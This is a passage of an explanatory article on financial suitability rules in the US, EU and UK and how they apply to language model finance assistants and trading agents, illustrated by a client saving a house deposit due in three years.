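# Suitability duties for language model financial assistants and the client's time horizon

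## What it means for financial advice to suit a client

In financial regulation, suitability is the requirement that an investment recommendation fit the client's circumstances, aims and attitude to risk. The same fund of company shares may be a sensible purchase for someone saving for retirement in thirty years and a bad one for someone who owes a tax bill in the spring. An adviser therefore needs to know the client as well as the product, and in particular when she will need the money and how much of it she can afford to lose.

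Regulators wrote these duties for human professionals and later applied them to automated services. People now take the same questions to language model assistants, which are general-purpose chat systems built on large language models. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, "How much of my savings should be in stocks?" A good answer depends on facts that the question leaves out.

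### Brokers and investment advisers

American law divides people who recommend investments into two main groups. A broker buys and sells securities (stocks, bonds, shares in funds) for customers and may recommend some of them. An investment adviser sells advice, often as part of ongoing management of a client's whole portfolio. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)*, a January 2020 briefing for Congress, brokers typically earn a commission on each trade, while advisers charge a fixed fee or a percentage of the assets they manage.

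The way advisers and brokers are paid gives them reasons to prefer some recommendations to others. An adviser who charges 1 percent a year on a $60,000 account earns $600 a year whether or not the client trades, but stops earning it when the client withdraws the money to buy a house. A broker on commission earns money only when the client trades. Rules on conflicts of interest make up much of the law on both professions.

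The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees brokers and larger advisers. Brokers must generally also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that writes conduct rules under SEC supervision.

From the late 1980s brokers moved into investment and retirement planning, often under titles such as "financial advisor", and more firms registered as both brokers and investment advisers. Surveys that the Congressional Research Service reviewed found that retail customers were often confused about which duties each owed them. In 2011 SEC staff recommended a single fiduciary standard for everyone who gives personal investment advice to retail customers. The SEC never adopted it, and in June 2019 passed a separate, tougher rule for brokers instead, leaving the advisers' duty in place.

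### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

That history left three standards, each stricter than the last, at least on paper.

Suitability is the least demanding standard. Under FINRA's Rule 2111, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer. FINRA's 2012 guidance splits this into three obligations. The broker must understand the product well enough to judge that it suits at least some investors, and must have grounds to think that it suits this customer. A broker who controls the account must also have grounds to think that the recommended trades, taken together, are not excessive. To judge what suits a particular customer, the broker uses her investment profile, the facts about her that a recommendation must take into account. *Regulation best interest*, the current federal rule for brokers (published in the eCFR), lists these as her age,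 tax status, finances, other investments, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance, plus anything else she discloses in connection with the recommendation.

Since June 2020, the federal rule Regulation Best Interest has governed what brokers recommend to people who invest for personal, family or household purposes. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and may not put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's. The firm must also disclose fees and conflicts in writing and end short-term sales contests for particular securities. In the release that accompanied *Regulation Best Interest*, the SEC said it aimed for a standard "beyond existing suitability obligations". FINRA does not apply Rule 2111 to recommendations that fall under the federal rule. For most private customers of American brokers, suitability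 is therefore now part of the best interest duty rather than a separate rule.

An investment adviser owes a client a fiduciary duty, which means acting on her behalf and putting her interests first. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on her objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to remove conflicts of interest, or to disclose them fully enough that the client can give informed consent. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the fiduciary duty binds the adviser "at all times" throughout the relationship, whereas a broker generally has no duty to monitor an account after a trade. This difference matters to a client with a deadline because her time horizon shortens even if she tells the adviser nothing new, and a portfolio that suited her with three years left may not suit her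 a year later.

The standards differ less than their names suggest. FINRA's 2012 guidance already cited cases in which a suitable recommendation had to be consistent with the customer's best interests, and critics of Regulation Best Interest later argued that it left the old suitability standard more or less intact. In the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, SEC staff say that the best interest rule and the fiduciary duty "generally yield substantially similar results" for retail investors. On time and risk, all three standards require the professional to consider much the same facts about the client. They differ more on conflicts of interest and on what the professional owes the client after the recommendation.

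### Horizon, patience, willingness and capacity

Four ideas about time and risk run together in ordinary talk about investing, and advice can go wrong by swapping one for another.

A time horizon is how long the client can leave money invested before she needs it. FINRA's answers to firms' questions about Rule 2111 tie the term to "a particular financial goal", so a client with several goals can have several horizons. A woman of 35 may have thirty years to invest for her pension and three for her house deposit. An adviser can estimate from her age when she will retire, but not when she wants to buy a house. FINRA accepts that a customer may keep different profiles for different accounts if the firm can show that she intended to.

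Time preference is how much less someone values a reward because it comes later. A person who is indifferent between $100 today and $110 in a year discounts the future at 10 percent a year, so a sum A due in t years is worth A / 1.10^t to her now. Time preference measures patience, and a very patient client may still need her house deposit in three years, when she plans to buy. The rules do not list time preference among the profile facts, but it needs a definition here because researchers also test language models for patience. A model's preference for the larger, later sum in such a test does not show whether it will take account of a client's deadline.

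Risk tolerance is how much risk the client is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss she can absorb without missing her goal or falling into hardship. Regulators blur the two. FINRA, for example, defines risk tolerance as the customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for the chance of higher returns. Bakshi and colleagues separate them, arguing that willingness is for the client to state, whereas age, income and wealth bear on capacity. A retired surgeon with a large pension who cannot sleep when markets fall has capacity without much tolerance. A student who trades options with next term's rent has high tolerance but little capacity, because she could not pay the rent if she lost the money.

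Advisers and survey researchers often measure willingness to take risk with a single question. In one version that Bakshi and colleagues used, people rate their willingness to take risks in financial matters from 0 to 10. The question doesn't cover the client's time horizon or what else they own.

A long horizon usually adds to a client's capacity for risk, since she can wait for a fallen market to recover. FINRA agrees but warns that some customers with long horizons do not want the extra risk, and that others cannot take it for reasons unrelated to their horizon. Language models differ in how they relate risk tolerance to horizon. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) describes a test in which three models filled in an investor questionnaire as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking person. All three models' risk scores reflected the assigned attitude, but GPT's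 answers implied a longer horizon as risk tolerance rose, while Gemini's implied a short one for the risk-seeker. Neither pattern is correct in general, because a risk-seeking investor may need her money next year or in 2060, and an assistant can find out which only by asking her.

### Robo-advisers and language model assistants

A robo-adviser is a service that uses fixed rules to turn a client's questionnaire answers into a portfolio. The simplest version is a table. One row might limit stocks to 20 percent for goals less than five years away, regardless of how much risk the client says she wants to take. An examiner can read that row, object to the limit, and know that every client in the row received the same treatment. Fixed rules can still be poor. Earlier work that Bakshi and colleagues cite found that robo-advisers map short questionnaires to portfolios in very different ways, though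 anyone with access to the rules can see where they differ.

A language model assistant has no such table. It generates each answer a word or part of a word at a time, based on the conversation so far and patterns learned in training. *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, a GPT-4-era paper by Caspi, Felber and Gillis, contrasts robo-advisers, whose algorithms are transparent, with language models, whose workings are opaque. It also notes that robo-advisers collect detailed information from their users, whereas chat assistants are typically general-purpose tools that may not have been designed for financial advice. If a user doesn't mention her deadline, the assistant may not ask about it.

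An outsider can learn how such a system weighs a client's time horizon against a risk rating only by giving it many client descriptions with varied facts and inferring a rule from its answers. The inferred rule is approximate and may not hold for the next version of the model.

Generated answers also carry a risk of frame sensitivity, which a table of numbers mostly avoids. Frame sensitivity is a change in a model's choice or advice caused by wording, order or context when the relevant facts are the same. Two clients in identical circumstances might ask about the same fund. One writes that it has a one-in-five chance of losing money by the time she needs the money, and the other writes that it has a four-in-five chance of not losing money over the same period. The assistant's advice is frame-sensitive if it steers the first client away from the fund and tells the second to buy. A robo-adviser's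 table would give both clients the same portfolio if they gave the same answers, though the wording of the questionnaire might have influenced those answers.

### A house deposit due in three years

These distinctions can cause trouble even with an ordinary client. Suppose a 35-year-old has saved $60,000 for a house deposit. She needs the money in three years and has no other savings. She rates her willingness to take financial risk at 8 out of 10.

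Her rating favors stocks. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models a set of household descriptions, pairing each description with every answer on the 0 to 10 scale. For clients under 40, the models recommended about 85 percent in stocks at an answer of 10, and the recommendation changed by an average of 8.4 percentage points for each point on the scale. That implies a little under 70 percent for an answer of 8, and probably somewhat more, since the models' response flattened near the top. The printed sample description includes the client's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, but not the date she needs the money. Putting 70 percent in stocks would be unremarkable for a 35-year-old who is willing to take risk and won't need the money for decades.

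Her time horizon, however, is a reason to take less risk. She has 70 percent of the deposit, or $42,000, in stocks. If prices fall by a third shortly before she is due to buy, she loses $14,000 and has about $46,000 left. Someone saving for retirement could wait for a recovery, but she would have to sell at the low price or put off buying the house. She has no other savings to fill the gap, so her capacity for loss is also small. Holding mostly savings deposits and short-dated government bonds would keep the purchase within reach, though she would give up the chance of a larger sum. Being able to sell a stock fund in a day or two would not help her, because she would get that day's price. FINRA also notes, in general terms, that an investment can be easy to sell and still be too risky for a particular customer.

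The 8 may still accurately reflect how she feels about financial risk in general, and it might matter more if some of her other circumstances were more flexible than they look. A competent adviser would ask whether she would be happy to buy in six years instead of three. If so, she can absorb a larger loss than the description suggests.

No single portfolio is correct for a given client. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, accept that reasonable advisers will disagree about exact allocations. They assume only that a recommendation meant to reflect a client's full circumstances should not depend almost entirely on one of them. They gave 1,000 invented client profiles to four OpenAI models and estimated which facts best predicted the portfolios the models recommended. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, with age and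 investment timeline well behind. The exception was the full-size GPT-5.4, where the weight was spread more evenly.

That imbalance would do little visible harm to many clients, because their horizon and risk tolerance call for similar portfolios. But the two call for different portfolios for the woman with the deposit, who needs the money in three years. An assistant that responds mainly to her risk tolerance score of 8 will recommend a portfolio for someone willing to take risk, and the question is whether that advice can suit her.

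## When an assistant's answer counts as regulated advice

The suitability rules bind only the people and firms that the law classes as brokers or advisers. If the woman with the house deposit has a brother-in-law who tells her to put 70 percent of it in stocks, he owes her nothing under those rules, but an investment adviser who tells her the same thing may have breached a fiduciary duty. A language model is neither a person nor a company, so it cannot owe her a duty. Any duty would fall on the company that runs the assistant or, where the assistant can trade, on the broker that holds her account.

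### Assistants that read a user's accounts

In May 2026 OpenAI began letting American subscribers to its Pro plan connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT through Plaid, a company that passes account data from banks to apps. In its launch post, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. With accounts connected, ChatGPT can read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts. It can also store what OpenAI calls financial memories, such as a user's remark that she is saving to buy a car early next year, which includes both a goal and a time horizon.

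The launch post shows two answers to the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT suggested general steps, such as cutting two or three subscriptions and setting up an automatic transfer on payday. With linked accounts, it used a $110,000 salary and three months of spending to propose a $450 monthly cap on dining and an automatic $500 monthly transfer into savings. Neither answer recommends an investment. But OpenAI also includes a five-year home-buying plan as an example, and someone following a plan like that soon has to decide where to keep the deposit.

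Anthropic followed on November 5 with a test version for US subscribers on its paid plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) offers users "straight answers from the accounts you connect". Claude can access balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) notes that it has no access to investment holdings. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, adds that it cannot see a user's retirement account or mortgage rate. Claude could therefore find $60,000 in a savings account but have no information about the owner's other investments unless she described them. Perplexity, another AI company, also links checking, savings, card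 and loan accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*.

OpenAI states on its help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, or fiduciary. It describes the answers as informational, makes users responsible for their own decisions, and says ChatGPT cannot trade or move money. On the same page, it invites users to ask how their portfolio is allocated and to think through tradeoffs such as raising their retirement contributions. OpenAI has also opened the feature to free users. Keverenge reports that Anthropic warns that Claude can make mistakes, tells users to verify important figures, and carries no sponsored financial recommendations.

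Other companies accept adviser status from the start. Global Predictions, which runs the AI portfolio service PortfolioPilot, is a registered investment adviser and owes its clients a fiduciary duty regardless of what software drafts the advice. The SEC's 2024 case against the company concerned its marketing claims. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are investment advisers depends on how the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines the term.

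### Advice about securities, for pay, as a business

The Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers people who regularly issue reports on securities for pay. In 1987, SEC staff explained that they interpret the parts of this definition broadly.

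Much of what people ask a finance assistant has nothing to do with securities. The Act doesn't cover an answer about how much the woman should save each month or whether she should pay off a credit card first, but it does cover an answer about whether to move her deposit from a savings account into a stock fund. The adviser need not name a particular fund, because the staff counted advice on the merits of securities compared with other investments. This holds even though Claude cannot see her holdings, because the definition depends on what the advice is about, and she can still ask Claude about stocks.

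Compensation is easy to show for a paid plan. The staff treated any economic benefit as compensation, even without a separate advisory fee, so part of a monthly subscription would probably count. Compensation is harder to show for free users of ChatGPT, but the benefit can come from someone other than the person who gets the advice, so advertising or referral income might count. OpenAI hopes to let a user go from a credit card recommendation to an application through partners such as Intuit. A credit card is not a security, but if a fund company paid for a similar introduction, the payment would look much more like compensation for investment advice.

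The providers have more room to dispute whether they are in the *business* of giving such advice. The staff said in 1987 that advice need not be a firm's main activity, so OpenAI could be in that business even though it sells a general assistant that people also use to write code and plan holidays. A firm is in the business if it holds itself out as giving investment advice, charges separately for it, or gives specific investment advice on more than rare occasions. OpenAI disclaims the role of adviser and doesn't charge separately for Finances, so the remaining question is how often ChatGPT gives specific investment advice.

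Under the staff's guidance, telling a client to divide her money among securities, life insurance and tangible assets is too general to count as specific advice, but telling her what percentage to put in growth stock funds and what percentage in money market funds does count. An assistant that tells the woman to keep some of her savings in stocks is probably giving general advice, while one that tells her to put 70 percent in a stock index fund and the rest in short-term government bonds is giving specific advice. An answer of just "70 percent in stocks", the form that Bakshi and colleagues collected from their seven models, is somewhere in between. So many people ask assistants these questions that specific answers are probably not rare.

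OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks, and reported a score of 79 out of 100 for the default model. This testing makes it harder for OpenAI to present the financial answers as incidental to a general product, though careful testing is no reason to call a company an adviser.

The SEC regulates the firms behind robo-advisers as advisers even though no employee writes or sees the answers, which undercuts a provider's objection that it advises nobody for that reason. A robo-adviser firm does choose the rules that its software follows, whereas OpenAI did not decide what ChatGPT would tell this particular woman about her deposit. That difference might matter to whether OpenAI had been careless, but it seems a weak reason to say that OpenAI was not giving advice, because a firm could then escape the Act by making its software less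 predictable.

### The exclusion for publishers

A company that meets every part of the definition can still fall outside the Act if it publishes a genuine ("bona fide") newspaper, magazine or financial periodical that circulates generally and regularly. The leading case on this exclusion is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe sold investment newsletters with specific buy and sell recommendations. The SEC had already revoked his company's registration and barred him from associating with an investment adviser, and it wanted to stop the newsletters.

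The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. It held that Congress had aimed the Act at those who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns" and had wanted to avoid licensing the press. Lowe's newsletters went to anyone who paid, took no account of any reader's portfolio, and did not promote securities in which he had an interest. Their irregular schedule did not matter, because nothing suggested that he timed issues to market events. In a footnote, the Court thought it significant that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled subscribers' money, had delegated authority to make decisions for their accounts, or interacted with them individually about investments.

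Another footnote is more relevant to chat assistants because it concerns a telephone "hot line," which they resemble much more than they resemble the newsletter. A lower court had held that Lowe could not run the hot line for subscribers who wanted personalized advice. He did not challenge that part of the ruling, so the Supreme Court never decided the point.

Three justices thought Lowe was an adviser. Writing for them, Justice White noted that the definition expressly covers advice given "through publications or writings", and that 165 of the roughly 750 firms that registered in the Act's first year sold only uniform publications. White would have protected Lowe under the First Amendment instead, reasoning that the government may not stop a person from publishing altogether. Because the majority did not decide the constitutional question, a company that lost the argument over the exclusion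 could still raise a free speech defense.

In 2024, a trial court in New York applied *Lowe* to Seeking Alpha, which sells stock ratings and articles to more than 200,000 paying subscribers. Subscribers can link their brokerage accounts and receive alerts about the stocks they hold. Two subscribers sued to recover their fees, arguing that the company was an unregistered adviser. Judge Victor Marrero's *Decision and Order* in *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* dismissed the complaint. He reasoned that the linked accounts only let each subscriber filter material that every other subscriber could also find. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Seeking Alpha created any article, rating or warning for them and delivered it to them alone.

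The decision is a limited precedent. It comes from one trial judge, who applied state law that both sides agreed to read in line with the federal Act. The judge assumed the complaint's factual allegations were true and gave the plaintiffs leave to amend. The law firm Katten found the decision somewhat reassuring for publishers with customizable features, but advised firms that run automatic trading or provide model portfolios to remain vigilant.

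The publisher argument has some force for ChatGPT or Claude when a user asks what a bond fund is. The company offers the same service to the general public and doesn't control anyone's money, and the answer resembles a page in a beginner's guide. The argument is weaker when the answer draws on the user's own accounts. Seeking Alpha gave a stock the same rating for everyone, and a subscriber's portfolio determined only which ratings she received. ChatGPT wrote the savings plan with the $450 dining cap for one person, based on that person's salary and spending, and no other user could have looked it up. On Marrero's reasoning, such a plan is the kind of material the plaintiffs in *Lingley* failed to show.

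An assistant that composes new advice from general knowledge and a user's data is not filtering a publication, because a filter selects from text that already exists. A provider could argue that the model itself is the publication, identical for every user, and that the user's data only filters it. By that reasoning, a human adviser who applied one textbook to all her clients would also be a publisher.

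The provider has a stronger argument in the Court's reference to "fiduciary, person-to-person relationships", because nobody at OpenAI has a relationship with the user in the ordinary sense. Two of the three facts in the footnote are also missing, since neither Finances in ChatGPT nor Claude's version controls the user's money. The third, individualized interaction about investments, is present whenever a user asks about her own portfolio. Linked accounts make that interaction easier to prove but aren't essential, because a user who types in her age, savings and the date she hopes to buy a house will also get an answer about her own case.

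The exclusion probably covers an assistant's general explanations but not investment advice that it writes from a user's accounts and goals. A company that offers both may lose the exclusion even for the general explanations, because the Court also said that publications lose it when an adviser distributes them as a normal part of serving clients. Staying unregistered would not help a company that meets the definition of an adviser. White noted that the Act's ban on fraudulent conduct binds advisers whether or not they have registered, and courts derive the fiduciary duty from that ban. OpenAI may therefore have an adviser's duties even if it is right that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser.

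### Brokers' recommendations and agents that trade

A company becomes a broker by carrying out securities trades for others, which neither of these finance features can do. Regulation Best Interest matters when a broker puts an assistant in its own app or lets customers connect an outside one.

The rule applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. The SEC declined to define the word and kept FINRA's existing test, which is whether a customer would reasonably take a message as a call to action and whether it would influence her to trade. A message is more likely to qualify the more closely it is tailored to her. Under guidance that FINRA's predecessor issued in 2001, a broker made no recommendation by offering an online tool that let customers screen stocks by their own criteria, but did make one if the tool took a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and gave her a list of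 securities to buy, even with no employee involved. By the same reasoning, a broker's chat assistant could explain what a stock fund is without triggering the rule, but would trigger it by telling the woman to move her deposit into a named fund.

Trading agents, meaning language model systems that can take actions in an account as well as answer questions, are harder to classify. In June 2026 seven members of Congress, including Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to the SEC about brokers that let customers connect agents from other companies and have them trade. According to the letter, brokers state in their disclosures that they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and do not guarantee that an agent's output is suitable (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026).

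If that description holds up, the broker has recommended neither the agent nor the trade. An order from the agent then looks like one the customer placed herself, which the best interest rule generally does not cover. A disclaimer is unlikely to secure that treatment for a broker that promotes the connection to its customers, because whether something counts as a recommendation depends on how a customer would reasonably understand what the broker tells her.

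The developer of an agent that makes trades is in a weaker legal position than the provider of an assistant that only talks. Marrero discusses a 2006 SEC proceeding involving Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that used questionnaires to help subscribers choose a service and sent trading instructions straight to their brokers. The SEC found that Weiss had given personalized advice and in effect had discretion over its subscribers' trades, so the publisher exclusion did not apply. An agent that selects a fund and buys it for a customer does something similar.

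Much would depend on her instructions, however. If she tells the agent to buy ten shares of a named fund on Friday, it carries out her decision. If she tells it to invest her house deposit sensibly, it has to decide how much risk she can bear over three years. Weiss also chose the trades itself, whereas the developer of a general model may not know that anyone has connected it to a brokerage account. The broker could deny recommending anything, the developer could deny being an adviser, and the customer could find that nobody had a duty to fit her portfolio to her deadline.

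### What American officials have said

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers and funds, raised the question of how to classify AI tools in a speech to the fund industry on February 3, 2026. His main example was a narrower tool than ChatGPT. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports his suggestion that retail investors might question AI agents trained on a fund's documents and get answers in plain English. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Daly left open whether such tools amount to marketing or investment advice, whether they require registration, and who is responsible for the information they give.

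Daly thought the problems could be solved. He invited firms to propose pilot programs and to request no-action letters, in which SEC staff state that they would not recommend enforcement if a firm proceeded as described. This procedure suits a fund company that the SEC already regulates. A technology company that believes the securities laws do not apply to it has less reason to use it, since a request might suggest that the company had doubts.

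The members of Congress were more worried, warning that a model without the proper context might misjudge an investor's risk tolerance, investment horizon or need for ready cash, and make trades against her interest. They sent the SEC thirteen questions and asked for written answers by July 31, 2026. The questions included whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations under Regulation Best Interest, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. The members also asked whether those who provide or control agents will have to act in the user's best interest, and whether the SEC has enough authority to deal with the risks or needs new legislation. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software.

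The letter was addressed to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who set out a general position on AI in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026). He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. Under that position, a registered adviser is responsible for bad advice from a chat assistant on its website. Responsibility is less clear for trading agents, because the developer, the broker and the customer could each say that one of the others deployed the tool. The registration questions Atkins discussed in those remarks concerned blockchain trading software.

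### Personal recommendations in the EU and the UK

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines investment advice as giving a client a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments. To be personal, a recommendation must concern a particular instrument, and the firm must either present it as suitable for the client or base it on her circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count. This exception serves roughly the same purpose as the American publisher exclusion, and it would be hard to fit an answer given to one user in a private chat within it.

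The European test is narrower than the American one because it requires a particular instrument, and this matters for questions about time horizon. On its own, "Put 70 percent in stocks" is generic advice, outside the EU definition, because it names only a class of assets. This holds even if the assistant worked the figure out from the woman's age and savings. "Put 70 percent in this world stock fund" is a personal recommendation if the assistant bases it on her circumstances. The harm to her deposit would be much the same either way. Disclaimers also carry limited weight in the EU. In 2010 guidance on the definition of advice, the EU's committee of securities regulators concluded that when a firm tells a client a product would suit her needs, adding that this is not advice is unlikely to stop the statement from counting as advice.

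The UK kept the personal recommendation test after leaving the EU, but mainly for firms that the Financial Conduct Authority has already authorized. Unauthorized companies face an older, broader test, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether or not the advice reflects the investor's circumstances. An unauthorized provider could therefore be giving regulated advice if its assistant told a British user that a named fund was a good buy, even if the assistant had no information about her. The test would not cover telling her to put 70 percent of her deposit in stocks, because that advice doesn't concern a particular investment.

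## What the rules require about time horizon and risk

Suppose the woman with the house deposit asks a professional whom the rules clearly bind, such as an American broker or investment adviser, or an advisory firm in Paris or London. Each must take much the same steps in much the same order. The professional finds out about her, learns how the product behaves, decides whether it fits her, considers what might fit better and, in some relationships, checks again later. Her three-year deadline matters at every step, though the rules mention it explicitly only at some.

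Two rules govern recommendations by American brokers. The care obligation of Regulation Best Interest (eCFR) requires a broker making a recommendation to exercise "reasonable diligence, care, and skill." FINRA Rule 2111 covers recommendations that Regulation Best Interest does not, chiefly those to companies, charities and pension funds. Under what FINRA calls a modified exemption for institutions, a broker need not assess whether a recommendation suits a large institution if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can judge investment risks for itself and the institution confirms that it is doing so. A small company with cash set aside for next year's tax bill still gets the rule's full protection.

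The main text for investment advisers is the SEC's 2019 interpretation of their fiduciary duty. The SEC treats suitability as part of the duty to act in the client's best interest. It proposed a separate suitability rule in 1994 but never adopted it.

In the EU, the test comes from Article 25(2) of MiFID II and Articles 54 and 55 of the more detailed Delegated Regulation made under it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, publishes guidelines on applying these articles. The UK wrote the same test into the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook while it was still an EU member and has kept it there.

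### Collecting the facts

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to use reasonable diligence "to ascertain the customer's investment profile". When FINRA replaced its previous rule in 2012, it added time horizon to the profile, along with age, investment experience, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. The SEC later used the profile's nine facts in Regulation Best Interest.

The woman's deadline is relevant to three of the nine factors. Buying a home is her objective, and three years is her time horizon. She also needs to be able to turn her investments into cash without a significant loss of value, which FINRA calls a liquidity need. A broker who forgot to ask about her time horizon could therefore still learn of the deadline by asking about her objective or her liquidity needs.

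The list for investment advisers is shorter and includes neither time horizon nor risk tolerance. The SEC expects an adviser to ask a retail client, at a minimum, about her financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and financial goals. "Time horizon" appears later in the interpretation, among the features of an investment or strategy that an adviser should consider, along with volatility and the cost of exit.

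The omission probably means little, because an adviser can hardly understand the goal of buying a house without knowing roughly when the client means to buy it. The SEC staff's bulletin on the duty of care also gives brokers and advisers the same list of client information to consider, which includes time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. The bulletin gives the staff's views and doesn't bind firms as a rule would, but an adviser who never asked about timing would struggle to explain why.

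How much an adviser must ask depends on what the client hires them to do. For a comprehensive financial plan, the SEC would generally expect questions about the client's goals, income, investments, debts, marital status, taxes and insurance. A client who wants help with one account may need to answer fewer questions, but she still has to say what the account is for.

ESMA's *Consultation paper on review MiFID II Guidelines on suitability* (2022) groups the facts that European firms collect about a client into knowledge and experience, financial situation, and investment objectives. The time horizon falls under objectives. Article 54 of the Delegated Regulation requires firms to ask, where relevant, how long the client wishes to hold the investment, what her risk preferences are, and what the investment is for. The UK rules follow the same wording.

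A client may want to hold an investment for longer than she can. She might want to keep a world stock fund for ten years but have to sell it in three to pay for a house. The European rules address this partly under the heading of financial situation, which covers liquid assets and regular commitments, and partly through the question about the investment's purpose. A firm that asks only about the intended holding period could record "ten years" and never learn about the house purchase.

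### When the horizon is missing

The EU has the most direct rule on missing information. A firm that does not obtain the information it needs to assess suitability may not make a recommendation. The UK has the same prohibition for personal recommendations. What a firm needs is still open to argument, since Article 54 requires the holding period only "where relevant". But it is hard to see how the period could be irrelevant to an investment whose price may fall by a third.

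American brokers have more discretion. FINRA explains that a broker must "seek to obtain" and consider the relevant facts, so a customer's silence does not automatically rule out a recommendation. A firm can also decide not to ask for a fact if it has a reasonable, documented basis for thinking that the fact doesn't matter. In FINRA's examples, a firm might treat age as irrelevant for customers that are not people, or liquidity needs as irrelevant for customers to whom it recommends only liquid securities. The second exception would be a problem for the woman with the deposit, because a stock fund is liquid in the ordinary sense and the firm could skip asking about her liquidity needs. The firm would then depend more on having recorded her time horizon and objective.

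This discretion is limited, because a broker whose customer won't answer still has to consider whether the remaining facts are enough to judge the recommendation. The SEC explained in the release adopting Regulation Best Interest that a broker who recommends something without enough information for a reasonable basis breaches the care obligation. The practical result can be the same as in Europe. A broker who knows that a customer is 35 and likes risk, but not what the money is for, has a weak basis for putting most of it in stocks.

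The equivalent requirement for advisers is to make a reasonable inquiry. The SEC applies a version of it even to prospective clients. It believes that, to avoid liability for misleading a prospective client, an adviser should have enough information about her and her objectives before advising her on strategy or on what type of account to open.

### When two answers conflict

A client can also give contradictory answers about her time horizon. She might tick "more than ten years" on a form and then write in a comment box that she hopes to buy a house in three years.

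In Europe, ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* call for firms to look at a client's information as a whole, watch for contradictions and contact the client to resolve those that matter. ESMA's examples include a client with little experience but an aggressive attitude to risk, and one with a cautious profile but ambitious aims. Firms should also avoid relying too heavily on clients' assessments of themselves. The underlying rule is Article 54, which requires firms to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable, including checking for obvious inaccuracies.

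Regulation Best Interest has no separate provision on contradictions, so the duty to resolve them has to come from "reasonable diligence". FINRA lets a broker rely on a customer's answers unless there are red flags, and two incompatible dates for the same money are plainly a red flag. For advisers, the SEC considers it generally reasonable to rely on what the client says about her finances after a proper inquiry. It adds that an adviser is not at fault if the client turns out to have misled them. That protects an adviser whose client lied. It gives much less comfort to one who had both answers on file and used whichever was more convenient. (SEC staff dealt with inconsistent questionnaire answers more specifically in guidance for robo-advisers.)

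The woman's actual answers do not contradict each other. She can rate her willingness to take risk at 8 out of 10 and also need the money in three years. Asking her to correct one of these answers would make her profile less accurate. The adviser has to accept both and decide what portfolio they allow.

### Understanding the product

A broker must also understand the product, a requirement that FINRA calls reasonable-basis suitability. This includes knowing the product's appropriate holding period, because some investments make sense only if held for years and others only if held for a day or so.

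Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, are an example of the latter. Suppose an index falls from 100 to 90 one day, a loss of 10 percent, and returns to 100 the next, a gain of 11.1 percent. A fund that doubles each day's return falls from 100 to 80 and then rises 22.2 percent, to about 97.8. If this keeps happening, the fund's losses build up even though the index keeps returning to 100.

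The SEC describes complex products of this kind as short-term trading tools for sophisticated investors. In its view, they may not be in a retail client's best interest unless she has a specific short-term trading objective, and an adviser who recommends them would have to monitor them daily. "Short-term" here refers to how long the client holds the product, not how soon she needs the money. Three years is a short horizon for choosing between stocks and bonds but a very long time to hold a fund that resets every day.

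An adviser must also investigate an investment enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC cites its case against Larry Grossman, an advisory firm principal it held liable for recommending offshore private funds. Even an adviser who knows a client's time horizon precisely cannot judge whether a fund suits it without finding out if the client can withdraw her money.

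In the EU, providers of packaged products, including most funds sold to households, must publish a short key information document that states a recommended holding period. If that period is five years and the client needs her money in three, the adviser has a reason to look for another product. But a product with a recommended period of three years may still be too risky if the money is for a house deposit.

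### Matching the product to the client

The central requirement is that brokers have a "reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given her profile and the product's risks, rewards and costs. Rule 2111's customer-specific suitability requirement is similar but uses "suitable" instead of "best interest".

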